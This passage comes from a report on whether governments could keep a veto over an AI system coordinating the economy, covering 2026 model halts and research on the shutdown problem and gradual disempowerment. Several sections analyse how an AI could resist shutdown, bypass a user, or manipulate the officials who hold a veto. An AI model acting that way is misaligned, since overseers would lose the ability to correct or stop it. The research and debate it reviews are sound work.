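Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. A reporting duty could remove most of the 29-day delay in reporting, but it would do little about the 54 days before that, because a company can't report an incident before noticing it. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

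Australia did not know about the act in time to veto it, so the other four conditions for a veto were irrelevant. By September it could repair its website and demand an explanation, but there was nothing left to stop. The harm seems to have been small. But if an act were irreversible, such as emptying a reservoir, a truthful report 83 days later would not help a veto-holder. And in an economy with one coordinating system, that system would probably hold the records that could reveal the act.

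### Powers to halt a model

These cases used several different powers, and Europe has another.

| Power | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Keep foreign nationals from using a model |
| Supply-chain designation | US Department of War | Remove a supplier from the department's contracts |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
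| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | Nothing compulsory, because it is voluntary |

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and fine companies that don't comply. It can evaluate a model and hold talks with the company first, which is closer to the process Anthropic asked for in June than the letter it received. That should help the Commission know more before it acts, though it would act more slowly. The two American powers weren't designed to make AI safe. Export controls in particular are poorly suited to a jailbreak, because an American who misused Fable 5 would have done as much damage as a foreigner.

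The American government also gets companies to limit releases by asking. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, CNA reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A request is quick and needs no proof, but it leaves no formal decision for a court to review. It works only while the company is willing to comply, so governments couldn't rely on requests in a real dispute with a coordinating system.

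### Substitutes and foreign users

The Fable 5 order was bearable mainly because customers could switch to other models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running, as did its competitors' models. Suppose a firm used Fable 5 for 100 tasks a day and could do 85 of them with an older model. If it lost Fable 5 for 18 days, it would lose 270 of 1,800 tasks, an inconvenience it could survive. If one system also supplied the firm's materials, credit and electricity, losing that system would stop all 1,800 tasks.

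Substitute models also help officials judge whether a halt is justified. Anthropic could argue that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and the government could test GPT-5.5 to check. If there were only one system, nobody could check whether a worrying result was unusual or whether a safer design would avoid it. Restarting was easier too, because no stocks had run down while Fable 5 was off.

The order was not a veto for users outside the United States, because their governments hadn't asked for it and couldn't reverse it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser whom Kahn quotes, was astonished that the administration wanted to keep the best models from Britain and "every other non-American on Earth". Access returned first to selected American organisations, and the vetted users of Mythos 5 were still all American at the end of June.

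If a company in one country operated the coordinating system, that country's government could use the same kind of law to cut off other countries' supplies while keeping its own. It would be well placed to win any dispute over how the system should behave, and other governments would have to consider its reaction before using their own vetoes. Their best protection would be a substitute they controlled, even if it were worse. In June 2026, a British firm that lost access to Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, but that model belonged to the same American company and stayed available because Lutnick's letter hadn't named it.

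## Whether the system would accept a veto: the off-switch game

When the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June 2026, Anthropic's staff switched Fable 5 off, and no report suggests that the model did anything to stop them. A coordinating system might be able to prevent a shutdown, and it might have a reason to even without a survival instinct. A system with the goal of feeding the world next year can't pursue it while it is off, and the same is true of nearly any goal that takes time.

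AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four requirements from the researchers who framed the problem in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and stays correctable as it develops. In 2016, another group used a simple game to find when a system would let people turn it off without being specially programmed to.

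### Act, wait or switch off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for one human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

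Suppose the coordinating system wants to close the fertiliser plant from our earlier example. Using invented numbers, say it sees a 60% chance that the closure is worth +10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Closing the plant without waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the system waits for a government that always judges correctly, the government will allow a good closure and block a bad one, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

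Real governments make mistakes. If this one is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, whether the closure is good or bad, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 8 × *e* = 6 − 9.2*e*

This is more than 2.8 as long as *e* is below about 35%, so the system does better by consulting even a fairly poor judge than by acting alone.

| System's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *e* is below |
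|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 − 9.2*e* | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 − 9.6*e* | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 − 9.9*e* | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 − 9.98*e* | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

As the system becomes more confident, it has less to learn from asking. At 95% confidence, a government would have to be right about 96% of the time for the system to gain by waiting. A system that had coordinated the world's gas supply for ten years might well be that confident, often with good reason, and few ministries would be that accurate.

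When acting is worth more than switching off, the limit in the last column is the expected loss divided by the sum of the expected gain and loss (3.2 ÷ 9.2 in the first row). Confidence therefore matters less when the possible loss is huge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the act could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason that free information can't hurt someone who uses it well. But if the robot is certain of the act's value, waiting is best only if the human is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch would make the child less safe.

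"The Off-Switch Game" also models human error more realistically than a fixed error rate *e* does, because its human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that she allows an act worth *U* is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means she is a worse judge. With β at 5, she wrongly stops an act worth +10 about 12% of the time, and one worth +1 about 45% of the time. This probably overstates how well governments would judge, since a plan for a continent's electricity isn't easier to judge just because it is important.

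For a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

incentive to wait = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

where *r* measures how strongly her approval responds to the act's true value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if lightning operated the switch at random. The other term is what it gains because she has reasons for pressing it.

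Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. Such a system would be more willing to wait for a human decision, but it would choose worse acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss is steeper when the system has more acts to choose from, and a system coordinating the world economy would have millions. The researchers also assume that the robot can learn about the act's value only from the human. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

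The case for asking also assumes that waiting does no harm. In the 95% row, even a government that never makes a mistake improves the result by only 0.4, from 9.1 to 9.5. If the deliveries delayed by a 72-hour review lower the result by more than 0.4, a system that shares people's goals will do better by not waiting.

### When the system knows more than the human

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that would delete files for a user. The code is written for either the old version of her operating system or the new one. The assistant can see which code it has, but only the user knows which version she has. The four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff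 of 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with the new system should agree, because running the code is worth +2 to her. These choices give an average payoff of 1 across both users.

They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking, which is worth +1 on average, and asks only about new code. Users with the new system then agree and get +5, and the others refuse and get 0, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant's goals are identical to hers.

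The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant would never need to act alone. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a system that can pass on everything it observes can leave every decision to the human. A coordinating system couldn't pass on everything, because no parliament could absorb what it observes in every factory and port.

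Telling people a bit more can even backfire. If the user didn't know her own operating system, she could approve everything, for an average of 0.5, and the assistant would lose nothing by always asking. Once she finds out, the best policy is for it to stop asking about old code. Garber and colleagues show that limited communication between the two can also reduce how often the system defers. (A user who approves everything isn't checking much, of course, so the lost deference wasn't worth a lot.)

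A system that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask the human before acting. A government's veto would therefore be safest where the government knows something the system doesn't, such as what a nurse expects a factory closure to do to her clinic. That advantage would shrink as the system collected more data.

### When the goal itself contains an error

In both games, people lose nothing when the system acts alone, because it is trying to get what they want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers programmers who have made a mistake. (CIRL is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a system learns a person's goals from her behaviour.)

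In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In one case in ten, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system calculates +54 where the true value is −50. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, the faulty system takes the risky act whatever the human recommends. It does so even though it is still uncertain about what she wants, as the off-switch game requires. She loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 she can gain at most.

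*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Carey's example shows that the system must also be uncertain about the right thing.

Carey then adds a shutdown instruction. The faulty version of the system ignores the instruction if it can decide for itself whether to obey. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can ask for the safe act and order a shutdown if the system does something else, which gives her 0.9 on average. But hard-coding fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the instruction works.

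Changing the rewards doesn't reliably make a system accept shutdown. If the reward for shutting down is large, systems that work properly shut down too and achieve nothing. Engineers could instead set it equal to the reward the system would expect from continuing, a method called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, this works only if avoiding shutdown has some downside for the system, and it fails if avoiding shutdown brings even a tiny benefit.

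Carey's best argument is that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the system's goals being right, because people need it when everything else has failed, including the design of those goals. He would rather rely on one small module that engineers can verify. Governments have the same reason to want a switch that works regardless of what the coordinating system has concluded about their judgment.

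### The shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley doesn't assume that an AI system shares anyone's goals. In his model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or press it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. He proves that an agent that prefers the results of staying on will try to keep the button from being pressed, and that one that prefers the results of shutdown will try to get it pressed.

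For example, suppose staying on is worth 100 to the agent, shutdown is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 60. Cutting the chance to 10% raises that to 92, so the agent would give up as much as 32 to do it. Thornley, quoted by Clark, writes that such agents will often interfere "even in cases where it's costly to do so", and the more patient they are, the more they will give up to do so. An economic planner has to be patient, since a power station takes years to pay off.

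Thorstad replies that in this model nobody has asked the agent to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will care if it has ignored one.

How much this helps depends on the stakes. Suppose the system is 95% sure that the plant closure is worth +10, and the government, which errs one time in ten, objects. By Bayes' rule, the system's confidence falls to 68%, but the closure is still worth about +4.2 on average, so the system does better to go ahead. Now take an act with a 99.9% chance of being worth +10 and a 0.1% chance of being worth −5,000. Before any objection, it is worth about +5. An objection from the same government raises the chance of disaster to 0.9%. The act's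 value then drops to about −35, and the system stops.

Thorstad's reply is strongest for existential catastrophe, which is his subject. It is much weaker when a government wants to save one factory. It also requires a system that gives some weight to human welfare or wishes, and Thornley argues that designers will find it hard to create one that always does what people want. Thorstad answers that a system that doesn't always obey is still far from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

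Thorstad is more dismissive of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about situations that a system never met in training. They assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For each goal that favours shutdown in the new situation, they construct another that favours staying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the system can keep returning to. With nine such states, roughly one goal in ten would favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that training does shape behaviour in new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, won't be undecided about stealing an albino one. This is a fair criticism of the equal-likelihood assumption, but it doesn't show that systems will generalise correctly from the shutdown requests they have seen.

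### A system that doesn't mind how long it runs

Thornley proposes to avoid his own theorem by giving an agent incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job as a teacher and one as a nurse. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 a year for teaching would settle it. If it doesn't, she lacks a preference between the two jobs. Thornley wants agents that, in the same way, lack a preference between running for a short time and a long time. Such an agent would look for the best plan for one month and the best plan for ten years, but a slightly better ten-year plan would give it no reason to resist being switched off after a month.

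Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid. An agent could make the game longer by pressing a button. The agents learned to choose between the short and long games almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they played.

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets 100. The trained agent plays each game equally often and gets 50.5 on average, yet it receives a perfect score for usefulness because the experimenters compared its result in each game only with the best possible result for that length. A coordinating system trained this way might have no incentive to maintain its own computers. Thorstad would count that as a loss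 of performance, but it would suit governments that want to keep a veto, because people would have to do the maintenance and could refuse.

He thinks that whether the sacrifice is worth making depends on how strongly real systems would resist. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that some models act beyond what they are authorized to do, both in artificial tests such as those Thorstad reviews and in real incidents such as the Medicare breach. It does not show how a system running an economy would respond to a veto.

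### A benevolent system and an idle veto

Clark considers a system that wants people to be well off and whose designers made no mistake in writing its goal. It has no reason to remove people, since it is trying to increase their welfare. But nothing in the goal protects the veto. Officials sometimes block good plans because they fear lawsuits or political pressure, and each blocked plan reduces welfare. A system that is certain of its goal and its competence therefore gains if officials use the veto less, and it can bring that about without making the population worse off, roughly as Asimov's Machines do.

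Harming or manipulating the officials would count only slightly against the goal, because there are so few of them. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people hold the veto over advanced AI, counting staff at all the leading companies and their regulators, in a world of 8.1 billion. Suppose their vetoes lower humanity's total welfare by 0.1% and the system could recover all of it by influencing them. Even if this destroyed everything good in the officials' own lives, total welfare would fall by only 0.00025%, so the gain would be about 400 times the loss. The two would be equal only if about 8 million people held the veto.

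More generally, the welfare goal deters such influence only if the veto-holders' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that the system would gain. This is possible in a small community. If 200 members of a town of 10,000 oversee a system that serves only that town, they are 2% of the population, so harming them could outweigh a gain of up to 2%. Manipulating the whole public would also greatly set back the system's own goal, because the harm to each person would count. The deterrent is weakest when a few officials act for everyone, as they would in a world economy run by a single system.

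Clark's result depends on several conditions holding together:

- The goal adds up everyone's welfare and gives each person equal weight.
- It counts the harm to the officials, but no separate harm to the people they act for.
- The system contributes a large share of total welfare.
- It expects nothing useful from being overruled.
- Influencing the officials gains more than it costs.

A system that ran the world's economy would probably meet the condition about its contribution. The last condition can fail, reassuringly, if the system behaves so well that officials rarely have grounds to intervene, because there is then almost nothing to gain by influencing them.

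Clark also tested whether AI models would identify the basic incentive on their own. He described to eight models a system with a fixed goal that people could override, told them that overrides had no corrective value, and asked what followed. In 60 of 79 answers, the model concluded that the system had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. This supports the logic but, as Clark acknowledges, doesn't show what any model would do. The premises he gave the models also included his most disputed assumption.

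### If self-government is part of welfare

Whether only the officials are harmed depends on the theory of welfare. On a hedonic theory, only people's experiences count, so if officials never notice the influence and feel no worse, it does no harm, and the argument is strongest. The argument also works on theories that count damage to the officials' own judgment as a harm but count no other harm from the influence.

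It fails on theories that treat self-government as part of everybody's welfare. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment among the things a good life needs. Others, including Philip Pettit, hold that living under a power nobody can check is an injury even if that power never interferes. On these views, disabling the veto harms all 8.1 billion people. If losing self-government lowers each person's welfare by even 0.2%, the loss outweighs the 0.1% gain, however few officials there are.

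The argument also fails if the goal forbids the system to violate the officials' autonomy, whatever it would gain. And it can fail if the goal gives special weight to the worst-off, because harm to a single official may then count heavily.

Clark admits that this rules out every well-developed theory in which ordinary people's self-government matters. He defends his version on the practical grounds that designers train systems on what they can measure, and that income or reported satisfaction is easier to measure than whether people could still refuse. He seems right about measurement, but he concedes that nobody has shown that deployed systems have the kind of goals his argument needs.

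In the arrangement this report describes, the disagreement affects what governments should ask for. A system told to maximise health, income and satisfaction could count a veto that goes unused as an improvement. Governments would have to make sure the goal values their citizens' ability to refuse for its own sake, and check that the trained system still valued it. But they may have no right to change the goal.

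### Systems that value correction

Clark makes an exception for systems that expect to benefit from being overruled. One kind is the uncertain system in the off-switch game, which learns from the veto what people want. Another is certain of its goal but knows it makes mistakes in pursuing it. If such a system expects officials to catch errors worth 0.15% of total welfare, it would expect to lose more than it gained by silencing them for a 0.1% improvement. This protection doesn't depend on how many people hold the veto.

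But the system's incentive to accept a veto weakens as the system improves, because the officials have fewer errors to catch. It also weakens if the system becomes overconfident without improving. The system would then silence the officials and do worse by its own standards. Clark adds that a system could accept corrections while they were useful and start managing the officials later.

He suspects that most systems will be certain of their goals, since standard training doesn't give a system any doubt about its objective. He calls this a conjecture and says that present evidence is against it. Standard training also includes people correcting a model's errors, which might teach the model to expect useful corrections.

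Governments have some control over how useful their corrections are. If overseers rarely catch errors, as may have been true of the Polish clerks, a system has little reason to wait for their answer. It would have more reason to wait if they investigated how decisions turned out and regularly found mistakes it had missed.

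## Losing the veto by drift or by choice: gradual disempowerment and the 2026 dispute over handover

Governments could lose their veto even if a coordinating system never resists it. They could lose it gradually, without anyone planning it, as AI takes over the work that gave people influence. Or they could give it up deliberately in a handover, a transfer of governing decisions to AI systems, because they expect AI to decide better. Most research on the gradual loss dates from 2025 and 2026. The idea of a handover set off a public dispute between AI companies in November 2026.

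### Why markets and states have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why markets and governments give people roughly what they want. One reason is that people deliberately push for it by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The paper argues that it matters more that markets and governments can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for labour is about 60%. A company usually has to hire people and sell to them to make money, so it will serve them even if nobody in charge cares about them.

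Governments have needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him. Culture was limited in a similar way because ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

The economy, the state and culture depend on human participation, and AI could remove this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI seeks power or disobeys. A company that lets AI decide quickly will outcompete one that waits for human approval, and a government that automates its army will gain an advantage over one that doesn't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which will make it harder to do without AI later.

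In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford food. In a milder case, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while AI makes more and more of the decisions. The milder case would be enough to end an effective veto, and it would be much harder to notice.

Institutions can corrupt each other, so the state may not protect people from the market, and public opinion may not protect them from the state. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from automation could likewise lobby for weaker rules and advertise for public acceptance, then spend the resulting profits on more of both.

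A veto would weaken in several ways at once. People who get their news and advice from AI may not learn what the coordinating system is doing, or may not agree about it. A government with automated police and power stations employs fewer people who could carry out an order against the system. A country whose citizens have stopped learning to run farms and ports has little capacity to run them without the system.

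This account describes many competing AI systems, while the economy considered here has only one. A single system would end competition between firms, but countries could still compete for the investment it allocates. Clark treats this kind of drift and optimisation by a single system as independent routes to the same result, in which people keep formal authority but lose real power. If he is right, a perfectly obedient coordinating system would protect governments against the second route but not against drift.

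### A government that lives on the system's money

Falling tax revenue could gradually weaken a government's veto. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. If AI takes most jobs, governments will lose much of this money just as more people need support.

The obvious remedy is to tax AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a special tax on AI companies. A hypothetical budget shows how such a tax could affect a government in an economy run by one system.

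| Source of money | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 60 | 6 |
| Taxes on spending | 30 | 30 |
| Taxes on companies, later a levy on the system's output | 10 | 104 |
| Total | 100 | 140 |

The budget grows by 40 because the government now supports people who have no wages. The levy provides 74% of the budget. The government depends on the levy even more than this share suggests, because people pay some of the spending taxes out of their government support.

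Before automation, the largest single taxpayer might have provided 1% of the budget, and the treasury could easily have survived a late payment. Afterwards, the treasury needs 11.7 a month to pay its bills and gets 8.7 of that from the coordinating system. If one month's levy doesn't arrive, the government can pay only about a quarter of that month's bills.

The system wouldn't have to threaten anyone to discourage a veto. When a veto stops a profitable project, output and levy revenue fall, and the finance ministry will have forecast this before the cabinet meets. Citizens may also oppose the veto, since it could reduce their next payment. A general strike wouldn't help them, because hardly anyone needs their work.

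Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Redistribution protects people when the market no longer needs them, but it makes them depend on a state that doesn't need them either. That state in turn depends on the system it is supposed to overrule. Taxing AI still makes sense, because otherwise people without wages would have no income at all. Governments could build up financial reserves to get through a dispute with the system, but money would be little use if that system were the only supplier of food and fuel.

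Receipts from wage taxes could be highest shortly before they fall, so the treasury might get no early warning. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the first years of automation and collapse before it is complete. The collapse isn't certain, because Korinek and Suh also found, as Dorrell reports, that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough.

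### Oil states and concentrated power

Some governments already live on money that their citizens didn't earn. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the future of AI with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A ruler paid by oil companies gains little from educating people or listening to them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to lose interest in people for the same reason once their money comes from AI.

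Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5% of revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share of revenue from AI companies in rich countries approaches the share from oil in those two, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun.

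But their own evidence is mixed. They quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI models, lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

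Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers choose policies according to the threats they see to their hold on power. This is less reassuring than Oman's record suggests, because if rulers treat people well partly out of fear of them, automated surveillance and policing could remove that fear.

Norway is a better objection, because it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But about 70% of its revenue comes from elsewhere, and its economy still depends on Norwegian workers. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive partial dependence on resource money. No democracy has relied almost entirely on such money while its citizens had no work to withhold. Oman may be closer to the arrangement discussed here, since its people got better hospitals but no power to remove their ruler.

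Oil is an imperfect comparison for two reasons. A country can run out of oil, and it needs some people to pump it, so even a neglectful ruler has reasons to develop other industries. Drago and Laine think these reasons will disappear with AI. An oil state also controls how much its wells produce, whereas a coordinating system would itself decide how much output there was to tax.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries more about the people in charge of AI than about AI itself. In what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, governments desperate for growth exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb industries such as energy and logistics, then become partners of the security services. They can punish a country by denying it access to essential software, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. A government that tried to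 use its veto might find itself in a dispute with the system's operator, backed by the operator's home country.

Carvalho notes that this concentration depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies. Competition policy is therefore one of his main remedies, but it comes too late if a single system already coordinates the economy. He also expects competition with AI to discourage people from learning skills, until human productivity collapses. That would make it harder to fall back on human labor, even if ownership were spread widely.

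### Would people notice in time?

Honest AI advisers that are well aligned, meaning that they reliably try to do what people want, should warn a government that it is losing control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that each system could follow its instructions faithfully, but they argue that this isn't enough to solve the problem, because the pressure comes from competition rather than bad advice.

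Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One requires human approval for large investments and grows at 2% a year, while the other doesn't and grows at 5%. After 30 years the careful country is 81% richer than before, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to about 30%. Even if it had foreseen this from the start, it would have had to choose between its approval rule and its influence, unless it could persuade the other country to adopt the same rule.

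Better advisers could help with that too, by drafting agreements, finding terms that both countries accept and checking that each complies. Kulveit and colleagues' own proposed remedies include tools for forecasting and bargaining. The objection is therefore stronger if it covers advisers who help people cooperate as well as those who issue warnings.

Individuals may also ignore warnings about themselves. In a 2023 Pew survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over 20 years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

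Another objection is that people will keep their legal rights to vote and own shares even if nobody needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. But that decline took generations and many aristocrats stayed rich, so the example gives more reason to worry about people's power than about their comfort.

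Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Most do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to retire themselves. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, there would be few such workers to support them.

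Progress in AI might also stop before people become unnecessary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI could never do more than 70% of the work, the people doing the rest could still stop the economy by going on strike. They might be a small and privileged group, but the coordinating system would have to take them seriously.

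### Attempts to model and measure the loss

So far researchers have produced more diagrams and definitions than measurements. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart that runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford basic needs. It classifies the process as unintended, non-linear and caused by many agents. The flowchart shows where someone could intervene, but not how likely each step is to lead to the next.

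*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The number is shorthand, because any actual score would depend on judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose. The paper's definition of permanent disempowerment, that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, is more useful. By that definition, a government that hasn't used its veto for ten years but keeps trained engineers and an independent power grid is in a much better position than one that has kept neither.

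Researchers also disagree about where the process would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It takes for granted that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results, but the source it cites dates from 2014. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) puts more weight on politicians' attention. It argues that they rush to help industries that visibly collapse but neglect the slow decline of people's role in the economy. In its scenario, elections continue, but the winners ratify what algorithms recommend. Neither paper offers data showing that the feedback is strong enough to continue by itself.

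*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is more empirical, studying how people use AI models in practice. It warns that teams of people and AI could outperform people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values. But it distinguishes the disempowerment of a person in a particular situation from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so even many disempowering conversations would not prove that a society had lost control.

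Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex laws have become. These figures would measure how much people delegate to AI, but not whether they could take back control. A country where AI made 20% of decisions could be less able to reverse them than one where AI made 90%.

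The probabilities people quote are therefore personal judgments. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result. No existing model or data set could confirm such a number.

### The dispute over handover

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources said some employees associated with Amodei thought people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

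Executives at rival companies had already started to criticise the idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" was "a terrible sales pitch".

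Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He doubted that claim, but wrote that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimate government or the right to run their own affairs to become safer or more efficient. He would therefore reject a handover even to an AI that governed better than any parliament.

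An Anthropic spokesperson added that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Consistent with this, Amodei argued in June that governments should be able to block or reverse a model's deployment if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

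Some of Amodei's other remarks could suggest that he favours a handover. The Straits Times reports that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems "will be the leaders" and would give orders to people and to other AIs, though this was a forecast, not a recommendation. In February 2026 he said of decisions on which lives or safety depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could mean letting AI diagnose patients or drive cars. An old internal slide by his co-founder Jared Kaplan mentioned a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but in a question about the company's vision. None of this proves that Amodei secretly favours a handover, and what the unnamed sources say may be true of some of his staff but not of him.

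The more important problem is that Amodei's reply separates governing from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks AI can do many tasks from start to finish, but accepts that some of this automation may need limits. For example, he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision, and he would slow some deployments to protect jobs.

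Running the world's economy falls on both sides of this line. Scheduling one steel mill is a task, but scheduling all of them is governing, because it decides which countries get hospitals and which get railways, even if no single instruction looks like governing. Amodei's denial rules out choosing a handover, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone choosing it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal was.

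Amodei also accused other chief executives of repeating slogans about AI being just a tool while their products did nothing differently. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* quotes him describing some of this as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". His criticism is fair, because Wang's and Altman's statements don't specify which decisions their companies would refuse to automate. But it also applies to Anthropic, whose share prospectus says that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

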